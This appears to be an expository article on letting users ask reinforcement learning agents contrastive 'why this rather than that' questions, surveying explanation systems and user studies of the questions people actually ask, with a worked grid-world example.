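# Letting End Users Ask Reinforcement Learning Agents Their Own Contrastive Questions

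## What a contrastive question to a learning agent is

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a car changed lanes rather than braking, or why a robot cleared the rubble before rather than after fighting the fire. Reinforcement learning agents are programs that learn how to act by trying things out and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody writes down rules for how such an agent behaves, so nobody can look up why it made a particular move. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make this behaviour understandable through words, diagrams or video clips.

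Most systems that explain reinforcement learning agents answer a question their designers picked. In *ASQ-IT*, which presents a system that lets users search for clips of an agent's behaviour, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) complain that existing explanations reflect researchers' ideas of what matters rather than users'. This criticism applies most strongly to contrastive questions, because the alternative after "rather than" is usually something the user expected, and designers can only guess at it.

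### An agent on a small grid

Grid worlds are a common test bed in this field. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses one in which an agent travels from the bottom left to the top right past traps, a forest and a monster. An imagined user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up. A smaller grid is enough to introduce the ideas.

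| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | | | | Goal |
| **Row 2** | | Wall | | |
| **Row 1** | Start | | Trap | |

At each step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. It cannot leave the grid or enter the wall, and a run ends when it reaches the goal or the trap. The cell it occupies is the *state* and the move it makes is the *action*. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what happens. Here it is 10 for entering the goal, −10 for entering the trap and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. After training, this agent's policy is to climb the left column and then go right along the top row. If someone sets it down in the bottom row between the start and the trap, it goes left, back to the start.

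Training aims for a high total reward over a whole run, and it usually counts later rewards for less. It does this by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps after the first one by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is the *discounted return*. The agent's route takes five moves, so with γ = 0.9 the goal's reward of 10 counts as 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, at the start.

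The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At the start, the value of "up" is the 6.56 just worked out, and the value of "right" is about 5.31. If the agent steps right, its policy takes it back left and then through the usual five moves, so it makes seven moves in all and the return is 10 × 0.9⁶. Larger problems can't be worked out by hand, so researchers estimate action values by averaging the return over many *rollouts*, which are simulated runs of a policy from a chosen state. Rollouts need a simulator, or at least a model of how the environment responds to actions. Where no model exists, van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning one alongside the agent.

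### Fact and foil

A user watches an agent take its first step up, toward a goal three columns to the right and two rows up. The user expected it to start by going right, since the goal is farther in that direction, and asks, "Why did you go up rather than right?" Going up is the *fact*, what happened, and going right is the *foil*, what the user expected or proposes instead. Miller (2017) took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that introduced AI researchers to work on explanation from philosophy and psychology.

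The foil matters because a cause can explain the fact against one foil but not another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, imagines a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs well at altitude and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie. It does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams also runs well at altitude. In the grid, "because the goal is further up" explains why the agent went up rather than staying put, but not why it went up rather than right, since the goal is also further to the right. For that contrast, the user needs to know that the bottom row leads to a dead end between the wall and the trap.

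Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He admits that this works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. Ideally, he says, we would compare a case with itself in a world where things went otherwise, but normally we have to settle for a similar case in this world. With a simulated agent, we can come close to the ideal comparison by putting the agent back in the start cell, forcing the step to the right and watching what happens. Strictly, this shows where the foil leads. It explains the agent's choice only to the extent that training has tied the choice to those consequences.

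For van der Waa and colleagues, both the fact and the foil can be a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. "Why not right?" may mean one step to the right, after which the agent chooses its own actions, for a return of 5.31. It may also mean "right until you hit the edge, then up", which leads into the trap on the second move, for a return of −9. If the user meant the whole route and the system answers about the single step, its figures are correct but don't answer the user's question. To simulate a strategy, van der Waa and colleagues first turn it into a complete *foil policy* by adding a preference for the user's actions to the agent's learned action values.

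Users often leave out the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which may mean rather than leaving it shut, rather than opening the window, or rather than Michael opening it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning. People are good at guessing the foil from wording and tone, but Miller warns that it may be difficult or even infeasible for a machine to get the foil from a user, and that the machine may have to infer it. Defaulting to "why up rather than not up?" doesn't solve the problem, because Miller, following Lipton, holds that answering that question requires giving all the causes of the fact. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports the view of Van Bouwel and Weber that some plain why-questions come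 from curiosity and have no hidden foil, while contrastive ones typically follow a surprise. If they are right, a system that forces every user to name an alternative will sometimes get one that the user never had in mind.

### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

Because a foil is contrary to fact, some authors call it the counterfactual case. Miller reserves that word for the imagined situation in which a *cause* is absent. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) make the same distinction in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, where a counterfactual concerns other causes of an outcome and a contrast concerns a different outcome.

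"Why up rather than right?" is thus a contrastive question, and "Would you still have gone up if there had been no trap?" is a counterfactual one. The answer to the second is "perhaps not", because without the trap the bottom row offers a second route of five moves, and the two directions tie. This also helps answer the contrastive question by showing that the trap is part of why up is better than right. But the user has to supply a different behaviour for the contrastive question and a different world for the counterfactual one. A menu of actions lets people ask why the agent did not go right, but not what it would do in a grid without a trap.

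The terms vary even within Miller's work. His formal treatment, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), calls "Why P rather than Q?" a "counterfactual question" to distinguish it from a "bi-factual" question, which asks about two things that both happened. An example of a bi-factual question is "Why do you go up in the bottom row but right in the top row?"

### Three things that "why not?" can mean

If a user asks only "Why not right?", the reason may be that the agent's current policy never goes right, that the environment does not permit it, or that it is permitted but earns less reward. Different evidence is needed to confirm each one.

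Whether the agent ever does what the user proposes depends on its policy. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) deals with teams of agents and users who propose a different order of tasks. It calls a proposal *feasible under a policy* if at least one run of that policy would carry it out. In the grid, the policy always picks the same action in a given cell and moves never fail, so there is exactly one run from the start. That run begins with a step up rather than right, so the answer is "From this cell I always go up." Where chance plays a part, the recorded runs may miss a rare one, so Boggess and colleagues do not treat a gap in their samples as proof that a proposal is infeasible. Their method simulates further runs, concentrating on states where the agents have already followed part of the proposal. Even then, it supports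 a claim of infeasibility only with high probability.

Whether the environment permits the foil is a separate question, and the policy's own runs are not enough to answer it. The agent can go right from the start, but a wall blocks that move one cell higher. A log of the agent's runs doesn't show this difference because the agent goes up from both cells. Finding it requires checking the rules of the grid or trying the move in a simulator. If the user asks "Why up rather than right?" in the higher cell, "There is a wall" is a complete answer without any comparison of returns.

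Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, build their explanations around this distinction. Their running example is a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. One user proposes walking left through the skull instead. That plan is invalid because the agent can only move left if there is no skull on the left. The system answers with this *precondition*, a condition that an action requires. Another user proposes attacking the skull. That would work, but attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, so the system answers with the cost.

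The same kind of comparison answers the question about the foil at the start of the grid. Going right is possible but returns 5.31, against 6.56 for going up, because it wastes two moves. This answer depends on the discount factor, which the designer chooses. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one, so both first steps return 10 and "up earns more" would be false. Sreedharan and colleagues remark in a footnote that the system could switch to the foil if it is at least as good as the agent's plan.

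Whether an alternative is "not permitted" or "earns less" depends partly on how the task is modelled. The trap in the grid carries a penalty of 10, so walking into it is a legal move with a low return. Sreedharan and colleagues also count violating a hard safety constraint as a failure, just like attempting an impossible action. If the trap were treated as such a constraint, the plan of following the bottom row would be invalid rather than low-earning, and the explanation would cite a precondition instead of a number.

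The agent may also be wrong, a possibility that all of these answers tend to obscure. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent decides soundly given its model of the task. But learned action values are estimates, and an agent that rarely tried going right in training may have a poor estimate of what it would earn by doing so. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their agent for the arcade game Frogger, which has to guide a frog up the screen to a lily pad, sometimes hopped down for no apparent reason. If a user then asks "Why not up?", going up may in fact have earned more. A system that quotes the agent's own values will present the mistake as justified, whereas rollouts of both alternatives in an accurate simulator could reveal it.

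### Who chooses the foil

Explanation systems differ in how much of the question they leave to the person asking. In some, the researcher writes all of it. Narayanan and colleagues, who found little advantage for contrastive explanations over complete ones, described a maze agent by how it differed from a second policy, the foil. They wrote the foil themselves. It goes up in the lower half of the maze and down otherwise, and stays put if something is in the way. Participants had to memorise it, and 98% passed a recall test, but this does not show what they would have expected the agent to do if they had not been taught the foil.

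A *question template* gives the user slots to fill. Boggess and colleagues cite the form "Why don't [agents] do [actions] in [states]?" from their earlier work. In the grid, this becomes "Why don't you go [right] when [at the start]?" The user now chooses the foil, provided it fits the template. "Right until the edge, then up" does not fit because the template only accepts an action under a condition, not a sequence.

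In a *restricted query language*, users compose a question from a fixed vocabulary and a few rules for combining it. In the system of Amitai and colleagues, users describe the beginning, the end and the whole of a clip by choosing *predicates*, named conditions such as "behind another car", from drop-down menus. The menus allow 30,000 different queries for the driving task and almost 11 billion for Frogger. A domain expert chose the predicates, so users can only compose queries from the expert's vocabulary. The queries also only retrieve clips of what the agent did; users cannot ask why it did one thing rather than another. The system is evidence that people can compose descriptions of behaviour, which is part of asking a contrastive question.

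With *free text*, users type questions in their own words, such as "the bottom row looks shorter, why not take that?" The question must then be converted into a foil that a computer can simulate or check. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), which explains why a plan suggested by the user cannot work, calls this conversion an obvious challenge for practical use. It adds that expert users could write their questions directly as formulas of temporal logic, a notation for how conditions follow one another over time. People without training in that notation could not do this. In van der Waa and colleagues' paper, the user's question is an ordinary English sentence, but the paper itself provides the corresponding reward rules, and the computation starts from those.

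Each step towards free text lets users specify more of the foil themselves, but also makes the system more likely to misread the question or be unable to answer it. How far can people with no training in machine learning go in that direction and still get a correct answer to the question they meant? That depends on what they ask, whether a language can express it, whether a method can compute the answer under the right sense of "why not", and whether the system interprets the foil as they intended. Researchers can demonstrate the computation on their own examples, but to study the other three they need users who bring their own foils.

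## Systems that answer questions set by their designers

A question template lets the user choose the foil, but the designer still chooses the form of the question. Researchers may also test such a system on examples they prepared themselves, in which case the participants chose neither the form nor the foil.

### Hayes and Shah's question templates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets people question a robot about its behaviour. It works with both hand-written control rules and learned policies. People can ask questions that follow the templates "When do you [action]?", "Why didn't you [action]?" and "What do you do when [condition]?" The foil in a "Why didn't you" question has to be a single action.

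The system needs a vocabulary of predicates, such as "in the first column", to answer questions. Amitai and colleagues note that it also learns a model of the domain and of the agent's policy from demonstrations that programmers have annotated, which requires access to the agent's code. Given a question such as "When do you go up?", the system searches for the states that match it, in this case those in which the agent goes up. It lists which predicates are true and false in each state, shortens the combined description and turns the result into a sentence.

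To follow these steps on the small grid from the previous section, suppose the system has recorded the agent's move in six cells and has three predicates.

| Cell | In the left column? | In the top row? | In the bottom row? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1, row 1 (start) | Yes | No | Yes | Up |
| Column 1, row 2 | Yes | No | No | Up |
| Column 1, row 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Column 2, row 3 | No | Yes | No | Right |
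| Column 3, row 3 | No | Yes | No | Right |
| Column 2, row 1 | No | No | Yes | Left |

If the user asks "When do you go up?", the first two cells match. The full answer would be "when I am in the left column, not in the top row and in the bottom row, or when I am in the left column, not in the top row and not in the bottom row." The *Quine-McCluskey algorithm*, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, shortens this by merging two descriptions that differ in exactly one predicate and dropping that predicate. These two differ only in whether the agent is in the bottom row, so they merge into "in the left column and not in the top row".

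The algorithm can't drop anything else. Without "not in the top row", the description would include the top left cell, where the agent goes right. Without "in the left column", it would include the cell beside the start, where the agent goes left. In larger problems, several descriptions usually remain after merging, and the algorithm picks the smallest set that still covers every matching state. Here only one remains, and the system produces the sentence "I go up when I am in the left column and not in the top row."

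Now suppose the user asks at the start, "Why didn't you go right?" Hayes and Shah's method compares similar states in which the agent takes each of the two actions. The agent goes right in three of the recorded cells, and merging their descriptions gives "in the top row and not in the bottom row". No cell is in both rows, so the algorithm can drop "not in the bottom row" as well. The answer is "I didn't go right because I was not in the top row. I go right when I am in the top row."

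This correctly describes the policy, but the user probably asked because the bottom row looked shorter, and the answer doesn't mention the dead end. It covers only the first sense of "why not?", that the current policy doesn't do this here. A designer could try to fix this by adding a predicate for whether going right is blocked or leads to a dead end. In the six recorded cells, that predicate is false exactly where the agent is in the top row, so "when I am in the top row" and "when nothing blocks the way right" are equally short and equally accurate. The algorithm has no basis for selecting the one that would help the user.

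A larger vocabulary also takes more computing time. Boggess and colleagues, whose system uses the same algorithm, give a worst-case time that grows with 3ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of predicates. This expression rises from about 19,000 for 10 predicates to about 780 million for 20. Designers thus have a practical reason to keep the vocabulary small, even though users can't ask about anything it leaves out.

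Hayes and Shah present their system as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, but Amitai and colleagues point out that Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on example use cases rather than in a user study.

### PolicyExplainer

A later study did test Hayes and Shah's method with people, as the baseline for a visual system called PolicyExplainer. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) built this system to answer the three questions in their paper's title, *Why? Why not? When?* They took the questions from earlier research and consulted three reinforcement learning experts about the design. Users click on the agent's chosen action in a state to ask why, drag from it to another action to ask why not, and click on an action's icon to ask when the agent takes it. They therefore choose both the state and the foil, but the foil is always one of the listed actions. There are six such actions in one of the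 test domains, where a taxi picks up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid.

The system draws its answers from a decision tree, which applies threshold tests to the features of a state until it reaches an action. Mishra and colleagues train the tree to reproduce the agent's policy. They let it overfit because they want to describe a known policy rather than predict new cases. The tree agrees with the policy at least 99% of the time. For a "why" question, the system displays the tests that lead from the top of the tree to the chosen action. For a "when" question, it displays the three branches that cover the most states among those ending in that action.

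For "why not", the system looks for the state closest to the current one in which the agent would take the action the user asked about. It measures closeness by the Euclidean distance between the two states' features. It then displays the rules for both states together so the user can see where they differ. If the features in our grid are the column and row numbers, the top left cell is the closest one to the start among the recorded cells where the agent goes right. The rules for these two cells differ in the row, so the user gets much the same answer as from Hayes and Shah's method.

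The approach fails if the agent never takes the user's action in any state. The agent in our grid never has a reason to go down, so when a user asks "Why not down?", the system has no second state to compare. An accurate answer would be "I never go down", but the system would need a separate rule to give it.

In another example, from their own robot domain, Mishra and colleagues trained a robot that can hold two boxes to carry only one at a time. They imagine a user who asks why it moved east instead of picking up the second box. The answer is that the robot picks up a box only when its remaining capacity is two, meaning that its hands are empty. This lets the user predict what the robot will do. But the robot does this because its designers trained it to be cautious, which rules about box positions and capacity cannot express. The interface also displays the action value of every available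 action, so users can at least see the agent's estimate of how much reward it would lose by following their suggestion.

Mishra and colleagues tested the system with ten computer science graduate students who had little or no experience of reinforcement learning. Each student completed nine timed trials with PolicyExplainer and nine with a simple interface to Hayes and Shah's method. The researchers chose the taxi states in advance, showed the students explanations of all three types, and asked them to report when they thought they understood.

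With PolicyExplainer, the students took on average 40 seconds for "why" questions, 59 for "why not" and 56 for "when". With the text explanations, they took 98, 87 and 56 seconds. The text averages leave out several trials in which students gave up, so they make the text seem quicker to use than it was. One student said the text explanations were "too much of mental effort". The students also rated the visual explanations significantly better for understanding, trust and effort. They interpreted every explanation correctly in the trials they completed. This is good evidence that the visual explanations are easier to read than long logical sentences, at least for computer science students. The trials did not test whether the students could think of useful questions to ask.

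The next stage came closer to testing that. For ten minutes, the students explored three domains freely, imagining that they supervised the agents and had to report anything unexpected. All ten looked at the box-carrying robot and found it the most interesting domain, and one singled out "why not" as especially useful for asking about it. The students could choose their own foils, but Mishra and colleagues report only their comments and ratings, not how many "why not" questions they asked, which actions they proposed or whether the answers addressed what had puzzled them. Each drag specifies a state and a foil exactly, so a log of the drags would have provided a small record of the foils that newcomers choose.

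Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also used the system, mainly on an agent that recommends drug combinations. They decided what to look at while a visualisation expert operated the interface. One researcher said the "why not" questions made the group think about other possibilities. That is encouraging, but because of the expert's help, we can't tell from these sessions whether the researchers could have asked the system these questions on their own.

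### Answers from a causal model

Rules like PolicyExplainer's describe when an agent takes an action but not what the action is for. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2019) answer "why" and "why not" questions by tracing the effects of actions. Their *action influence model* is a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of soldiers, and each arrow represents one quantity's influence on another through some action. The arrows never form a loop. *Structural equations* specify how each quantity depends on those that point to it.

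Their study used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and fight an opponent. To answer "Why did you build barracks?", the system follows the graph's arrows from the action toward the goal. With a simplified graph, it might report that barracks allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the system answers "Why didn't you build a supply depot?" by using the equations to work out both cases and reporting the differences. This answer is closer to what the user in our grid wanted because it describes where the actions lead. But the method can't answer anything without the graph, and its explanations can't include quantities missing from the graph.

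Madumal and colleagues divided 120 participants, aged 19 to 59, evenly among different types of explanation. On average, the participants rated their StarCraft II experience at about 2 out of 5. They watched videos of the agent playing and could ask several questions about each. The system answered with text and the relevant part of the graph. The participants therefore had some choice in what they asked, but only in the "why" and "why not" forms that the model can process.

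Afterwards, participants had to predict what the agent would do next. People who had seen explanations from the causal model predicted better and were more satisfied than those in the comparison groups, but did not trust the agent significantly more. Prediction is a stronger measure of understanding than asking people whether they feel they understand. In four of the prediction tasks, though, participants could explain the agent's behaviour by applying a causal chain they had already seen to different numbers. These tasks measure whether people can reuse an explanation in a similar situation, and a participant could score well on them without learning what they had wanted to know.

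In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants watched a clip of an agent playing, wrote down the causal dependencies they noticed and then compared them with a graph that the system had learned from the same gameplay. Their answers show what they believed before they saw an explanation, which is useful because foils tend to come from such beliefs. However, participants wrote claims about cause and effect, using representations that the researchers provided. They would need a separate step to turn such a claim into a question about the agent.

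### When the method supplies the foil

In VisionMask, the user doesn't supply a foil at all. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, designed it for agents that choose actions from images, such as the frames of a video game. For each available action, it produces a *saliency map*, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 according to how much it contributes to that action. The system then keeps the important parts of the image and replaces the rest with background:

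sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

Here, s is the original image, mᵢ is the map for action i, r is the background, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The researchers feed the masked image sᵢ back to the agent and see which action it prefers.

Zuo and colleagues train VisionMask so that the agent still picks its original action when it sees the image through that action's map. Seeing the image through any other action's map should make the agent less likely to pick that action. When it sees only the parts of the image that a map leaves out, it should have no preference among its actions. A penalty on the size of the map keeps the method from marking the whole image as important. They call this contrastive because the training compares the chosen action with the others, so VisionMask addresses why the agent chose that action rather than any other.

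The maps seem to capture much of what the agent relies on. In the six games and simulators that Zuo and colleagues tested, the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the original in 88% to almost 100% of cases. But a user who asks "Why left rather than jump?" has one alternative in mind. VisionMask produces a map for jumping, which the user could in principle look at, though it may be blank because Zuo and colleagues allow the maps for actions the agent did not choose to be all zeros.

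They also suggest removing a highlighted object from the image to answer questions of the form "Why this action instead of that one?" In an example from the 2024 preprint of the paper, the video game character Mario moves left to avoid a Piranha Plant, but jumps right when the researchers remove the plant. This shows that the plant influenced the decision, and it answers the counterfactual question of what the agent would have done without the plant. The alternative, jumping right, came from the experiment and not from the user, so a user who had expected Mario to jump straight up would still not know why he didn't.

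Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine state-action pairs with VisionMask's maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. Over 89% of participants found them helpful. The paper's abstract describes this as a significant improvement in understanding, which I don't think follows.

People may find a picture helpful without being able to predict what the agent will do next, and the participants didn't have to predict anything.

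### The case for preset questions

Researchers have good reason to choose the questions themselves. If participants ask their own, some questions will be harder than others, and differences in scores may have little to do with the explanations. Boggess and colleagues give this reason for preparing explanations in advance instead of letting participants raise queries during the study. Comparable conditions matter especially in randomised trials such as the one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). That trial divided 70 online participants into a group that received explanations and a control group, to test whether explanations help people recognise the causes of an agent's failures.

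A fixed set of questions also lets designers check beforehand that the system can answer all of them. If participants ask their own questions, they may spend most of a session on requests the system can't process, in which case researchers learn little about the quality of its answers.

Preset questions also save users work. Boggess and colleagues argue that asking users to specify the states and actions of a whole team of agents would be tedious if not impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Newcomers may also not know which moments to ask about, and a designer can point them to one, such as when a robot leaves a box behind. But Amitai and colleagues cite evidence that interaction and exploration make people less likely to over-rely on AI, so some of this effort may be worth keeping.

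Despite these advantages, preset questions don't test how a system handles new ones. If researchers pick ten questions that their system can answer, and it answers all ten well, we learn nothing about its *coverage*, the share of new users' questions that it can express. Preset questions also rule out misunderstandings about the foil, such as confusing a single step with a whole route, because the researchers enter the foil in exactly the form the system needs.

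Participants may also not care about the answer to a prepared question. A user who expected the robot to pick up the second box has a specific gap in their understanding and can judge whether the explanation fills it. A participant who reads a prepared question about that box may have had no expectation, so their ratings are useful for measuring whether the explanation is clear, but are weaker evidence that it resolves a real user's confusion.

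### Who chose the question and the foil

| Study | Source of the question | Source of the foil | What participants composed | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah | Designers' templates | The person asking, limited to one action | No user study | None; example use cases only |
| Mishra and colleagues, timed trials | Researchers | Researchers | Nothing | 10 computer science graduate students |
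| Mishra and colleagues, free exploration | Participants, within three forms | Participants, from the listed actions | Questions, by clicking and dragging | The same 10 students |
| Mishra and colleagues, expert sessions | Participants, within three forms | Participants, with an expert operating the system | Spoken requests | 3 HIV and vaccine researchers |
| Madumal and colleagues | Designers' "why" and "why not" forms; participants could ask several per video | One action, within the "why not" form | Nothing beyond these forms | 120 people aged 19 to 59 |
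| Zuo and colleagues | Researchers | The method, which uses all other actions | Nothing | 63 people |
| Boggess and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers, as an alternative plan | Nothing; they judged whether a further plan was feasible | 88 adults from university mailing lists |
| Amitai and colleagues | Menus of predicates that an expert chose | None; queries retrieve clips | Queries, from the menus | Laypeople in one study, people with some AI knowledge in another |

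## What people ask when nobody restricts them

Before designers settle on a vocabulary or a set of question forms, they can collect questions from people who have seen neither. They can use these questions to work out what a query language would need to express, and later to measure how many of them it covers. But the kinds of questions people ask depend heavily on what they watch and what researchers ask them to do. In one study, 93% of the questions were why-questions, while in two others only about 10% were.

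### Questions about plans

The 93% comes from Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They study automated planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions for reaching a goal. They used the website Prolific to recruit 15 people aged 21 to 39 with no background in planning. The participants received a detailed description of three scenarios, in which a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot placed objects on a grid. They watched an animated plan for each scenario. They then rewatched each video and wrote down questions until they had no more. For each question, they noted the moment that prompted it and their reason for asking, if they had one.

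The participants wrote 168 questions, about 11 each. Of these, 157 were why-questions, 6 were what-questions and 5 were how-questions. Why-questions predominated even when participants could ask anything, making up 65 of the 67 questions about the first video. For the second and third videos, the instructions allowed only questions about the plan's actions and decisions.

Krarup and colleagues then sorted the questions into eight classes. In the table below, the questions about the fisherman and the pink square come from participants. The other examples are made up to fit the paper's example warehouse, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, set up shelves and deliver pallets. In these examples, the plan's time units are assumed to be minutes.

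| What the question asks | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Why an action is missing from the plan | "Why doesn't Tom carry any pallets?" | 17 |
| Why an action is in the plan | "Why does Tom drive on to shelf 2?" | 75 |
| Why the agent does one action rather than another in a given state | "Why did Son swap with Fisherman?... Fisherman should pick up Daughter" | 35 |
| Why an action happens outside a time window rather than only inside it | "Why is Jerry still moving pallets after minute 10?" | 6 |
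| Why two actions happen in this order | "Why does Tom set up shelf 6 before shelf 1?" | 10 |
| Why an action doesn't happen within a time window | "Why doesn't Jerry load the second pallet in the first ten minutes?" | 2 |
| Why an action happens at this time rather than earlier or later | "Why does Jerry load the second pallet at minute 12 rather than at least five minutes earlier?" | 6 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | "Why did the pink square change to green?" | 17 |

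Krarup and colleagues count every class but the last as contrastive, for a total of 151 questions, or 89.9%. This figure depends on how they treat questions without a stated foil. When a participant asked only why an action happened, the researchers took the foil to be the action not happening. Almost half of the contrastive questions fall into this class.

That foil may not be the one the participant had in mind, just as Miller's question about why Elizabeth opened the door has several possible foils. In the warehouse, where two robots can't occupy the same place, "Why does Tom drive on to shelf 2?" could mean "rather than staying at shelf 1", and the answer would be that Jerry will need shelf 1 for the second pallet. If it means "rather than going back to shelf 6", the answer is that Jerry is already on his way there. The study is therefore better evidence of which events people question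 than of what they expected instead.

Krarup and colleagues also report that their method can handle 89.8% of the 168 questions. But they derived the classes from these same questions, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classes would cover questions from new people.

### Questions about games and household robots

StarCraft players asked far fewer why-questions. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had ten pairs of students watch a 16-minute replay and try to make sense of one player's decisions. All had played StarCraft, and none studied computer science. The researchers told them that this player was an AI with some flaws, though it was a human professional. They recorded the questions that the students asked each other while working, without asking them for any.

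Of the 202 questions, 148 were about what was happening or had happened, such as "When did he start building [a] robotics facility?" Another 16 were about what could happen, 9 about how the game works and 8 about whether an action was good. Only 21 were about why the player did or didn't do something. One likely reason is that so much happens in StarCraft that viewers miss a lot of it, and they have to know what happened before they can ask why.

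About half of the why-questions followed something unexpected, such as a large army that stayed in a corner. Pairs who thought the player was doing "the standard things" asked no why-questions. But people who were surprised did not always ask "why". One student said, "I don't get it, is he expanding?" Penney and colleagues classed this as a "what" question, but the student may well have expected the player to do something else. A search for foils only in sentences that begin with "why" will miss such cases.

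Commentators on professional matches are another possible source, because they try to answer questions that viewers have no way to ask. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) classified 1,024 of the commentators' explanations from ten tournament games by the question each one answered. Penney and colleagues report that 54% of the explanations in one of those games and 48% in another answered "what" questions. This fits the students' behaviour but is weaker evidence, because commentators are guessing what their audience wants to know and also have to entertain it.

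The largest collection concerns household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, gathered 1,893 questions from 100 people on Prolific. Each participant saw several short videos of robots doing chores and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video and report, they wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour and two more that such a robot should be able to answer.

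| Topic of the question | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | 417 | 21.4% |
| Abilities | "Can you do that faster?" | 245 | 12.6% |
| How well the task went | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" | 209 | 10.7% |
| Why | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 190 | 9.8% |
| State of the home | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | 157 | 8.1% |
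| Time | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | 126 | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew something | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | 125 | 6.4% |
| Beliefs, feelings and opinions | "Did you enjoy the task?" | 120 | 6.2% |
| Possible problems | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 118 | 6.1% |
| How the robot decided | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | 106 | 5.4% |
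| Future actions | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | 83 | 4.3% |
| Technical details | "How do you see the objects around you?" | 52 | 2.7% |

The numbers are sums of the paper's subcategories. They total 1,948 rather than 1,893, presumably because some questions have more than one label.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Wachowiak and colleagues estimate an average of 3.58 for why-questions, the second lowest of the twelve topics. Questions about possible problems had the highest average, at 4.01. Even the low-rated questions mattered to participants, but a system that answers only contrastive questions would leave out most of what they wanted to know.

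### How often people name the foil

People asked why at different rates in the three studies, but the share of why-questions that mentioned something the agent didn't do was fairly similar.

| | Krarup and colleagues | Penney and colleagues | Wachowiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the questions arose | Written while rewatching plans | Spoken to a partner | Written, four per scenario |
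| Questions | 168 | 202 | 1,893 |
| Why-questions | 157 | 21 | 190 |
| Why-questions that name an action the agent didn't take | 52 (33%) | 7 (33%) | 54 (28%) |

The last row combines classes that the researchers defined differently, and the StarCraft figure comes from only seven questions, so the match may be partly luck. The row also leaves out questions about order and timing. Still, in all three studies, most people who asked why did not say which action they had expected. If a system accepts only questions with a named foil, its designers need to help these people state one.

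The large difference in how often people asked "why" probably has several causes. Krarup and colleagues explained their scenarios in detail and let people rewatch short, simple animations, which left little to ask about what had happened. Wachowiak and colleagues found a similar effect in their data. Questions about details of what the robot did made up 36% of the questions about written reports but 16% of those about videos, where people could see those details for themselves.

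### Descriptions that a computer can't search for

The request itself also affects what people write. When Amitai and colleagues began designing their system for finding clips of an agent, they asked pilot participants which behaviours they would consider problematic, which positive, and which they would be curious to see. The people they quote replied with descriptions of the frog in Frogger: it "takes time before jumping on a log", it "gets across the obstacle the fastest", it finds a way over the road, it can escape from cars, or it can make longer jumps.

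A person who knows the game can picture all of these, but a computer needs more information to find them. In "takes time before jumping on a log," the waiting could start when the frog reaches the river or when a log first comes within reach, and it is unclear how many moves count as taking time. It is also unclear what counts as waiting, because the frog, as Amitai and colleagues describe it, hops in one of four directions at every step. It can pass the time only by hopping sideways or back.

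A searchable version might be "starts beside the river with a log directly ahead, ends on a log, and takes at least five steps in between." To make this a contrastive question, the participant would also have to say what the frog should have done, such as jump on the first log.

The reply "Gets across the obstacle the fastest" doesn't say what the frog is faster than. It could mean faster than in its other runs, faster than another agent, or as fast as the game allows. The reply also doesn't say whether the obstacle is the road or the river, which determines where the crossing starts and ends. Even with the start and end specified, nobody could tell from a single clip whether it shows the fastest crossing, so the system would have to compare it with others.

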